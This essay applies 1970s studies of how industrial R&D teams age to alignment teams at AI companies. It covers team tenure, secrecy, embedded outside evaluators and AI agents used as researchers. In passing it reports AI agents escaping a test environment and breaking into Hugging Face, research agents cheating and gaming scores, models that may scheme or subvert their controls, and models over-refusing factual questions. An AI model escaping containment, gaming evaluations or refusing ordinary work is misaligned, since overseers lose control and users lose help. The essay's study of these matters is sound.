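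Ancona and Caldwell suggest that diverse teams may be more creative but worse at putting their ideas into practice. They conclude that changing a team's composition alone will not improve its performance. The team also needs to be good at negotiating and resolving conflicts, and the company may have to shield it from internal politics and reward its members for the team's results rather than their department's.

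They compared different teams at one time and did not follow any team through a change of members, and they measured tenure as time with the organisation, not with the project. Their results therefore do not show what happens when a manager adds two strangers to a team of long-standing colleagues, but they do make it risky to assume that the benefits of newcomers will outweigh the loss of teamwork. That loss might be worth accepting in a team that has stopped producing anything new, where there is less valuable teamwork to lose.

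### Keeping the same people

A group can take in a newcomer temporarily without losing anybody. Arrow and McGrath (1993), in *Membership Matters*, followed 22 groups of three to five people over time and gave some of them a temporary member, or guest. Groups that had a guest, or whose membership changed without intervention, for example through absences, did better on a task that called for reflection but not on other kinds of task. The industrial equivalent would be a visiting researcher or an engineer on loan. Such a visit takes up a desk and some of the group's time, and it ends by itself if it fails. But the small groups in this study are very different from a team that has spent five years on one project.

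Other remedies aim at the attitude itself. Hannen and colleagues, whose survey of 565 R&D projects linked the not-invented-here attitude to lower success, also studied perspective-taking as a way to contain it. An engineer using this approach tries to understand what the outsider offering a solution wanted to achieve, what he had to work with, and why the solution made sense to him. The aim is to judge the idea on its merits rather than reject it by reflex.

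Perspective-taking needs no transfers and could fit into an ordinary design review. But engineers may do it without real effort, or may become more generous towards bad ideas as well as good ones. A useful trial would therefore give them a mix of outside proposals of known quality and test whether they became better at telling good from bad, not just more likely to accept proposals. The 565 projects were also not a sample of long-serving groups, in which the attitude should be hardest to change.

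Small psychological exercises can also have side effects. The writing exercise that Menon, Thompson and Choi used made people more open to colleagues but less eager to look outside the organization, so it would suit a group that quarrels with other departments better than one that has lost touch with its field.

Perspective-taking is also harder in an isolated group, because it draws on what people already know about the outsider. An engineer who has not spoken to a university chemist for six years knows little that would help him imagine how she sees his problem.

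## Alignment teams at AI companies: how old, how stable and how closed they are

The remedies tried on industrial groups rely on the group being free to talk to outsiders. Alignment teams at AI companies, which research how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, need permission for much of that talk because their work often involves unreleased models and training methods that their employers treat as confidential. Four companies show most of the range in how old, stable and closed these teams are: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Safe Superintelligence, a small start-up.

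Comparing alignment teams with Katz and Allen's fifty groups requires estimating group longevity, the average time that current members have spent on the project. This average cannot exceed the team's age. Growth rates and the author lists of papers narrow the estimate a little, but author lists include people who helped with only one paper and omit staff who wrote none.

### OpenAI's short-lived teams

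In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. About ten months later both leaders resigned, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over the alignment work and left for Anthropic three months later.

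OpenAI also set up a Preparedness team in October 2023 to work out whether its models posed catastrophic risks, and a small Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission. The Mission Alignment team did little technical research, but its history is similar.

| Team | Formed | Ended | Longest possible time together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
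| Preparedness | October 2023 | July 2026 (OpenAI disputes this) | 2 years 9 months |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | February 2026 | 1 year 5 months |

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded Preparedness and gave its work on biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied that the team still exists and that the people leading those areas all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two accounts agree on who does the work but not on whether those people still form a team. This matters for group longevity because members who move to other groups start there with no tenure.

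Dates like these can also make a group look younger than it is. Leike had run alignment research at OpenAI since 2021, so some members of Superalignment had worked together before it had that name. A few may have kept working on the same problems with the same colleagues after the team closed.

The leadership has changed about as often as the teams. Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). He had been at the company for five years but had run safety systems only since 2024. OpenAI's safety teams now report to a vice-president for research and safety, the second time in under two years that the company has placed them under a research lead. In early October it dismissed three more safety researchers in a dispute over how they had handled information.

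### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can) has older origins. DeepMind researchers were publishing on the subject by 2016, so a few people could have spent a decade on it by now.

The average must be much lower, because the team has grown fast. Its leads wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far that year. That multiplies the head count by 1.39 × 1.37 = 1.9, so at least 47% of the members had joined in the previous twenty months, and more if anybody had left. If the newcomers had been there ten months on average and the rest four years (the four years is invented), group longevity would have been about 2.5 years. Since then it could have risen by up to a year for each year that passed, or hardly at all if hiring continued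 at that pace.

Anthropic's interpretability team studies the internal workings of neural networks to learn how they reach their answers. Chris Olah, one of the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021, built the team, which is about as old as the company. The team's first long paper, from December 2021, has 25 authors. Its May 2024 paper on the internal workings of Claude 3 Sonnet has 26, and only four people are on both lists.

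The team's staff probably changed less than the small overlap between the two author lists suggests. The 2021 list includes much of what was then a small company, including its chief executive, and many of those people never belonged to the team. The later list is a better guide to tenure. Of its 26 authors, 22 had been on the team for less than two and a half years in May 2024, unless they had joined earlier without appearing on the first paper. The team's founding members could have passed five years in 2026, but average tenure was almost certainly well short of that.

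Anthropic's alignment science team works on tests and training methods, including ways to catch a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, days after leaving OpenAI, to lead a new alignment team.

He had also worked at DeepMind before OpenAI, so he has worked at three of the four companies. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote Anthropic's 2021 paper, later led interpretability research at DeepMind. Departing employees can't take documents with them, but they keep a sense of which approaches failed.

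### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). Its stated purpose is to build an AI that is more capable than people and, above all, safe, so one could call the whole firm an alignment team. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reports that the company has more than 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. The Hebrew version adds that Sutskever's co-founders were Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, and that Gross has since left for Meta.

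By November 2026, nobody can have worked there for more than 2 years and 5 months. If the company hired at a steady pace and lost few people, average tenure is about half that, or 1.2 years. Even if it then stopped hiring and everybody stayed, the average would not reach five years until the second half of 2030. Katz's groups had at most 15 professionals, so fifty people presumably make up several groups, and some of them may be much newer than the company.

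Ilya Sutskever's company is the youngest of the four and by far the most closed. By July 2026 it had released no product and given no public demonstration, though an investor said in August that a first model was days away. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* quotes Sutskever as saying that the research concentrates on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. Exame reports that the chip maker Nvidia invested only after getting "rare access" to that research. An investor bound by confidentiality can judge whether the work is promising but can't share what it saw, and outside researchers have nothing to criticise or build on.

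### What the other three publish

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish alignment research, much of it on their own websites. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI defended its record by pointing to its papers on whether people can monitor a model's reasoning, the tests it had released for others to use, and its alignment blog.

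The best-known change in publication rules since 2025 was at DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its internal review of papers and could hold back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. The reported reason was competition, not safety. A paper on detecting deceptive models might therefore pass quickly, unless it also revealed how Google trains Gemini, its main line of models.

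Even when a company publishes research on a model's internal workings, outsiders need the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to check the results. Google publishes the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models, and DeepMind's interpretability researchers have released tools for examining them. OpenAI released two models with open weights in August 2025. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, although it has released code that applies one of its interpretability methods to other companies' open models. Outsiders can therefore try some of these teams' methods, but they mostly have to judge the most advanced models by their answers.

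### Fellows and an exchange of tests

Fellowships bring outsiders into contact with the teams for a few months at a time. In December 2024, Anthropic opened a programme that pays fellows for about six months of safety research guided by its staff. Fellows work mainly with open models and public interfaces, and aim to publish a paper. Researchers at Anthropic and DeepMind also mentor people through MATS, an independent training programme for alignment researchers.

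This arrangement avoids most confidentiality problems because fellows don't need to see internal systems. But for the same reason, they are poorly placed to tell a team that its internal methods are mistaken. They also tend to be junior and may be hoping for a job.

In the early summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, so they gave few wrong answers but were less useful.

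Each company learned what a rival's tests revealed about its products, which its own staff could not have found out alone. But the exercise was closer to product testing than to sharing research, because neither team examined how the other trained its models or had access to anything unreleased.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside organizations had tested models for years before 2026. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. The assessors included METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models covertly work against their developers. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem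 with external testing* (2025) lists protection against "blind spots" as one reason for inviting such tests.

The companies promised more openness after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to it. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise. Google did not, but later that month it signed the White House accord, in which companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

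Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). The terms for three of these arrangements differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
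|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Task | Assessing Anthropic's risks and practices | Finding out whether models try to subvert the controls on them | Judging OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Main limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, data and employees | Selected models and tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
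| Main limits on publishing | Narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Redactions; remarks by employees need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Redactions; nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's staff have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story on NDTV. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture is also an evaluator. Anthropic pays for its work and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

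OpenAI's programme is harder to reconcile with what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, they must tell the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

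Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four assessors good choices and welcomes the programme, but argues that it falls short of the September pledge. Judging by the published terms, that seems right. A six-week pilot can still find important faults in a company's tests, and Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

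These evaluators also differ from the outside professionals in Katz and Allen's conversation logs. An engineer phoned a university chemist for help with a problem, whereas METR and Transluce mainly check the company's claims and report on them. Goodfire comes closest to the older kind of contact, since the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research has done something similar, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier joint projects, including one that stress-tested a training method OpenAI had designed to prevent scheming.

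Some contact between alignment researchers and outsiders happens without a formal agreement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as an auditor, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that houses some of those employees. This is a fair objection to relying on METR as an independent check on Anthropic. The same ties make it likely that some alignment researchers often talk to informed outsiders, much as Katz and Tushman's gatekeepers did, although nobody outside can count those conversations.

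### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him, without giving details, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, and adds that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni says the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He denies leaking anything. The researchers' open letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

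OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what their letter describes, and that it has never fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. On either account, the dispute was about what employees may tell outsiders, and their former colleagues now know they can be fired for misjudging it. OpenAI could make the limits clearer by publishing what staff may discuss with approved evaluators.

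### The companies' reasons for secrecy

Anthropic has explained most directly why it keeps some information private. It writes that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It presents the embedded evaluators as a substitute, since they see the evidence in private and publish their conclusions. In 2023, it also wrote that it generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable because it does not want to speed up progress in the field.

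OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave two of these reasons, the "competitive landscape" and the safety implications of such models, for withholding the model's size and training methods. OpenAI defended the October dismissals by writing that it "cannot do the work in front of us" without a high degree of trust among colleagues. DeepMind responded to the report about its embargo by saying that its new policies preserve its teams' ability to publish. Safe Superintelligence said when it launched that working on a single product would insulate it from short-term commercial pressure, which explains why it sells nothing yet but doesn't explain why it publishes so little.

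The danger of misuse is a strong reason to withhold test results on biological weapons or instructions for evading a safeguard. It is a weaker reason to withhold a method for reading a model's internal states, because the method mostly helps people who want to understand the model, though that understanding can also help someone build a more capable one.

The commercial reason applies more widely and is harder for an outsider to test. One of Reuters' sources said that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to assessing its models' risks. For example, one of the claims Apollo is checking is that training gave models no incentive to subvert their controls. To check this, it has to examine training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training, which are among the things a competitor would most like to see.

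## What the industrial studies imply for long-running closed alignment teams

No published study seems to have measured how long alignment researchers stay on a team, how much they talk to people outside it and how good their work is. Predictions that a closed alignment team will go stale are therefore based on analogy, mostly with engineers who worked on fibres and plastics in the 1970s.

The nearest measurement covers whole fields rather than individual teams. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines co-authorship in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on AI safety or on AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as bias. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. Overall, 83.1% of collaborations stayed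 within one field.

These figures may overstate the separation between the fields. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of authors with at least two papers as mixed, because their papers matched keywords from both fields. But the three percentages are consistent only if there are no mixed authors. For every 100 collaborations within safety, 73.5% implies 36 between the fields, and 68.2% then implies 77 within ethics. That puts 177 of 213 collaborations within a single field, or 83.1%. The calculation must have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one field. The study also excludes preprints and blog posts, where much alignment work first appears, and it misses teams that publish nothing.

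### What alignment researchers think about insularity

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* collects the views of several people in the field. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 about why safety researchers outside universities avoid the usual machine-learning conferences. One answer he tended to hear was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." This resembles the engineers' folklore about a monopoly of knowledge, but it could also be roughly true if most specialists in a small field work in a few offices.

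Other critics think the field agrees too readily on what to study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they ignore mainstream venues. One would expect such reinvention from not-invented-here syndrome, although the complaints come from the people whose work the newcomers overlooked. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a forum essay, claims that most safety researchers pick easy problems over ones that might decide whether humanity survives. The essay mostly assumes this is true and goes on to explain why.

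Defenders of a closed circle mainly cite speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said that people he already knew were much easier to take on than strangers he had to vet. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* argues that secrecy and collaboration can coexist in an organisation that is "open on the inside, closed to the outside". It argues that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, was the candidate for this role but had not lived up to it, and that the institute should run several small teams on very different approaches.

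Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, thinks it would be a mistake for everyone to invent an alignment strategy from scratch. But he forms his own view before choosing among existing strategies, partly because he thinks this improves a group's collective judgement.

All of this is opinion. It shows that people in the field worry about insularity, but none of it compares insular teams with open ones.

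### Reasons to expect the same decline

Poor feedback is the best reason to think that isolation would hurt an alignment team more than it hurt Katz and Allen's engineers. An engineer who has lost touch with his field still eventually finds out whether the fibre breaks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment researchers have no equivalent test, because they can't safely release a very capable AI where it could do serious damage and count how often it misbehaves. They use stand-ins, such as honesty tests, and then have to judge what the results imply about how the AI would behave in such settings.

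Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks that lack clear criteria and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. Experiments corrected physicists' belief in an aether that carried light, but an overconfident safety assessment might be discovered only after a company has deployed a misaligned model. Their list of such tasks also includes deciding which research directions to fund and whether the whole body of work is broad enough. A team whose members all think alike is badly placed to make these decisions, and its results won't correct its mistakes.

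Teams may also share beliefs because of whom they recruit. Katz suggested in his December 1980 paper that stable groups tend to recruit, and attract, people who "fit in". In AI safety, much of that sorting seems to happen before anyone joins a team. Applications to the MATS training programme have grown about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and many researchers in the Bay Area and London also live with, date and befriend one another. Critics of research on scheming (AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals) wrote that the papers come mostly from overlapping authors in one tight-knit community, and warned of "groupthink". Recruits from that community lower a team's average tenure but may not add disagreement, and in March's model newcomers helped because their beliefs differed.

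Katz and Allen suggested that stable groups resist new ideas partly because they are committed to past choices. This is harder to judge in alignment teams. Some alignment programmes have run for years, and companies have advertised them. But Transformer also reports that Google DeepMind effectively pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, which is a good counterexample if the researchers made that choice, but not if their managers did.

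In Katz and Allen's account, a group loses its outside contacts over years, whereas secrecy may leave a closed team without them from the start. The harm would not depend on how long members had worked together, since the link reported in 1979 between outside contact and research groups' ratings did not concern tenure.

Researchers on a closed team can still read outside work, but confidentiality limits what they can tell outsiders about their own problems, so they get only general advice. It also delays or prevents checking by others. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. This was a pilot with a single coder, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. The test is also a little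 unfair, since a paper can hardly cite a replication done after its publication, but an unpublished result won't get that later check either.

Secrecy may affect which problems a team takes on. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers largely for how they would look, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. This is one anonymous account and may not be typical.

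### Reasons to doubt it

Fast growth and frequent departures keep average tenure on alignment teams low, and probably none of the teams described in the previous section averages five years yet. OpenAI's teams may have had too little time together. The newest groups in the fifty-group study also had low ratings, so a company that reorganises its safety staff every year or two may never benefit from people learning to work together.

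A team inside a large company also has many colleagues who work under the same confidentiality rules. Katz found that talk with the rest of the department and laboratory did not differ with group longevity, so these contacts may last even when outside contacts don't. But they may be less useful than they appear, since Transformer reports that access to models varies within companies and that some employees say they have little more access than academics do.

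Colleagues inside the company may also be unreliable critics on safety. Katz thought that a group's performance suffers when it loses contact with its most demanding evaluators. A company's other staff have reasons to want good news about its models. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for talk of its downsides. An alignment team could therefore talk with colleagues constantly and still not hear from the people most likely to object.

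In the fifty-group study, Katz and Allen concluded that development groups did no worse when they talked less with outside professionals, because gatekeepers kept them informed, although the long-serving development groups had no gatekeepers. This exception seems to favour closed teams. By Katz and Allen's reasoning, a closed team can do without widespread outside contact if someone maintains it on the team's behalf, so the exception gives little support to a team in which nobody is allowed to do so.

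### Is alignment work research or development?

How much a closed team loses should depend on its type of work, and parts of alignment work fit each of Katz's three definitions.

| Type of work, as Katz defined it | Alignment work that seems to fit | Contact that went with higher ratings in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Research: new knowledge, or new concepts that are not yet for operational use | Working out how a neural network represents a statement it "knows" to be false | Outside professionals and fellow members |
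| Development: combining known concepts into a distinctly new product or process | Designing the alignment training for a company's next model | Other divisions of the company |
| Technical service: improving existing products | Stopping a deployed model from falling for a new trick that gets round its rules | Outside professionals in the 1979 analysis, fellow members in Katz's later essay |

If the pattern carries over, an interpretability team would suffer most from secrecy towards the outside world. A team that trains production models would suffer more from restrictions inside the company, for example if it could not talk freely with the people who build the underlying model. Companies that limit information sharing between teams to prevent leaks would then particularly harm the production team. The evidence on research groups is thin, because the study included only a dozen of them.

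The distinction is also less stable than it looks in the table, because secrecy can make research more like development. A team that studies an unreleased model with private tools, and has its own names for what it finds, isn't allowed to give outsiders the long briefing they would need to offer useful advice.

A closed team can do part of its work on models that anyone can download, as Anthropic's fellows mostly do, and check privately whether the findings hold for the company's own model. Outsiders can then criticise the method, though not the final result. But open models tend to be less capable, and the behaviour that worries the team may appear only in the company's model.

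### Should the five-year mark be shorter for AI?

Katz and Allen's five-year line drew on an estimate of the half-life of technical information from a 1972 book by S. S. Dubin. That estimate describes engineers of the period, and there is no well-established figure for AI. The share of someone's knowledge that is still current after *t* years without any updating is

2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the half-life. With a half-life of five years, a researcher who learns nothing new is 87% current after one year and 50% after five. With a half-life of two years, an invented figure, the shares are 71% after one year and 18% after five. Hobbhahn's remark would turn five years into five months if anyone took it literally, which would put nearly every alignment team past its best before its members had settled in.

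Doubling the yearly rate of decay in Katz and Allen's fitted curve moves its peak from 2.7 years to about 1.4 and lowers the peak rating from 4.9 to 4.0. The numbers aren't a guide to staffing, but they illustrate a problem with simply rotating people faster. Newcomers still need time to learn the work and each other, so a team in a fast-moving field can't get back to the old peak by changing its members sooner. It would have to slow the decay by keeping its members informed.

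Whether the mark should move depends on what caused the lower ratings. If the old groups did badly because their knowledge was out of date, the mark should shorten as the field speeds up. If members had settled into their roles and stopped asking each other questions, there is no obvious reason for a faster field to shorten it, since people presumably take about as long to get used to their colleagues in an AI company as they did in a chemical laboratory. If the cause was commitment to old choices, the mark might shorten somewhat, because a team that makes more decisions in a year has more to defend. The fifty-group study did not separate these causes, so setting a shorter mark for AI means guessing which one was responsible.

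### Remedies for a team that can't talk freely

Confidentiality changes what each remedy costs. The table gives the likely effects, which nobody has tested on alignment teams.

| Remedy | Main benefit | Risk of leaks | Loss of know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation within the company | Fresh questions from people already under its confidentiality rules | Low, though more employees learn the secrets | Moderate, since former members are still there to ask |
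| Rotation between organisations | Assumptions formed under a different employer | High | High, and the other organisation may gain it |
| Visitors under confidentiality | Criticism from outsiders who have seen the actual work | Moderate | None |
| Gatekeepers | Outside news without everyone needing permission to talk | Moderate, and concentrated in one person | None until that person leaves |
| Demanding managers | Pressure to meet clear goals | Very low | Small, unless veterans resign |

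Rotation within the company is the easiest to arrange, but it increases the number of people who know the team's secrets. Suppose a team of ten replaces two members at the end of every year, and each person who knows its secrets has a 1% chance per year of leaking them. Over five years, a stable team accumulates 50 person-years of risk and the rotating team accumulates 70, because former members still know the secrets. The chance of at least one leak rises from about 40% to about 50%. The real leak rates are unknown, but the extra risk is probably smaller than this because old secrets lose value. The more serious objection is that colleagues from the same company may share most of the team's assumptions and its employer's interests.

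Rotation between organisations brings in more disagreement, and researchers already do it informally by changing jobs. But a company loses control of what they take with them, and rivals are unlikely to lend each other people who know their training methods. Exchanges with universities or non-profit evaluators look more feasible because those organisations don't sell competing models. Visiting researchers still couldn't use most of what they learned in their next paper, which would put off anyone who depends on publications.

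A team can host visitors without changing its membership. Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted embedded evaluators, which shows that companies will accept visitors on some terms. Those evaluators mostly check claims, so a team would also need a visitor whose task was to argue with it about its choice of problem. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure, intended to reconcile openness with the need to protect commercial secrets and dangerous information, and a procedure for ruling on disputed cases. Similar rules would help visitors and hosts agree in advance on what a visitor may repeat.

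A gatekeeper in a closed team has an awkward job, because asking good questions gives information away. If he asks three outside experts about the same obscure technique, he has told them what his team is working on. He can also lose his job over it, as Tomek Korbak's account of his dismissal by OpenAI suggests, and a dismissal will make others slower to volunteer. Among the research projects that Katz and Tushman studied, those with gatekeepers also had lower ratings. Gatekeepers therefore suit a team that trains production models better than an interpretability team, whose members would probably gain more from direct contact with outsiders.

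Demanding managers pose almost no risk of leaks, and Katz linked them to better ratings in long-serving groups. Those managers could set targets for schedule, cost and technical performance, but much of what matters in alignment has no agreed measure. A manager who insists on measurable progress may push the team towards whatever has a benchmark, a habit that *The Field of AI Alignment* criticises. Managers could instead demand explicit disagreement. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a project published by the research organisation FAR.AI, asked safety researchers to answer from their own picture of the world and avoid deferring to others. A manager could ask the same of each member of a closed team in private. If ten people independently give the same reasons for the team's main bet, the bet may still be right, but the manager has learned that the team is unlikely to notice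 if it is wrong.

### AI agents as new members

AI agents can join a closed team without any of the staffing costs, and they know the published literature broadly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested such agents as researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study done mostly at Anthropic. Teams of five agents, running on the company's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one measurable failure at a time, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). The agents read a shared survey of earlier work, proposed training methods, tried each on a small open model for about 30 minutes and posted the results on a forum for their teammates. A run could last 48 hours.

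These agents were in one respect permanent newcomers, because every attempt began as a fresh session with only a memory file of what the agent had already tried. They still converged on one approach for each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. Long tenure can't explain the convergence, so replacing the agents with fresh copies would not have prevented it.

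However, on two of the ten failures the agents switched methods once another did better, which a group committed to its past choices would be slow to do. The narrowing also did not clearly hurt, since how widely the agents explored did not correlate with their scores.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas would help. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, and started one run from each. These runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. Chen and colleagues point out that both sets of agents had read the same human-written literature. The result therefore suggests only that an extra idea at the start adds little where a benchmark quickly shows which method works, not that outside ideas are worthless.

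Pushing the agents to be original had mixed results. In two further runs, an AI judge had to rate a method as sufficiently novel before an agent could use it. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, so by this judge's standard the agents' ordinary work was no more conventional than the researchers'. In a separate audit using simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy. The filter looks like an easy way to find alternatives, but not a reliable way to find better ones.

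Other work points to the same tendency to converge. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes research agents settling on a small set of code edits because these reliably raise the score, even when the underlying system has not improved. A pilot study in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) found that an AI tool repeated research directions across different people, even in a small community. Two closed teams that never speak could therefore drift towards the same ideas by consulting the same model.

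Shared assumptions could do the most harm in review. In Chen and colleagues' study, the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, proposed the methods, checked the code and confirmed suspected cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, but that count leaves out any cheating the model could not recognise. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents with the same weights and training data will make correlated mistakes. If five independent reviewers each miss a certain flaw 20% of the time, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵). Five copies of a model that fail on exactly the same flaws will all miss it one time in five. A team that counts the five approvals as independent evidence would be badly overconfident.

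Agents may be more useful as gatekeepers than as critics. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a sycophancy run, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference, though each comparison used single runs. An agent running on the company's own machines could keep a closed team up to date with published work while revealing little to outsiders beyond its search queries. It could not supply what people leave out of their papers, which Katz thought was the main thing engineers learned from conversation.

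Cheap labour from AI agents could also widen a team's search. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports an earlier experiment in which agents closed 97% of the performance gap that remains when a weaker model supervises a stronger one, against 23% for two researchers who had spent seven days on it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a field with far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. Agents cost roughly $4 an hour in computing fees, against the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human participants, so a team can afford to try ideas that its senior members think unpromising. Somebody has to ask the agents to try such ideas, because agents left to themselves mostly followed the literature.

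All of these results come from scored tasks, which resemble development or technical service more than research. Chen and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to open-ended work that is hard to supervise, which is where a closed team most needs someone to challenge its judgements. An inexpensive experiment would be to have another developer's open-weight model review the team's arguments. The model can run inside the company, so nothing leaks, and its mistakes should overlap less with those of the company's own model, although it will have learned from much of the same public literature.
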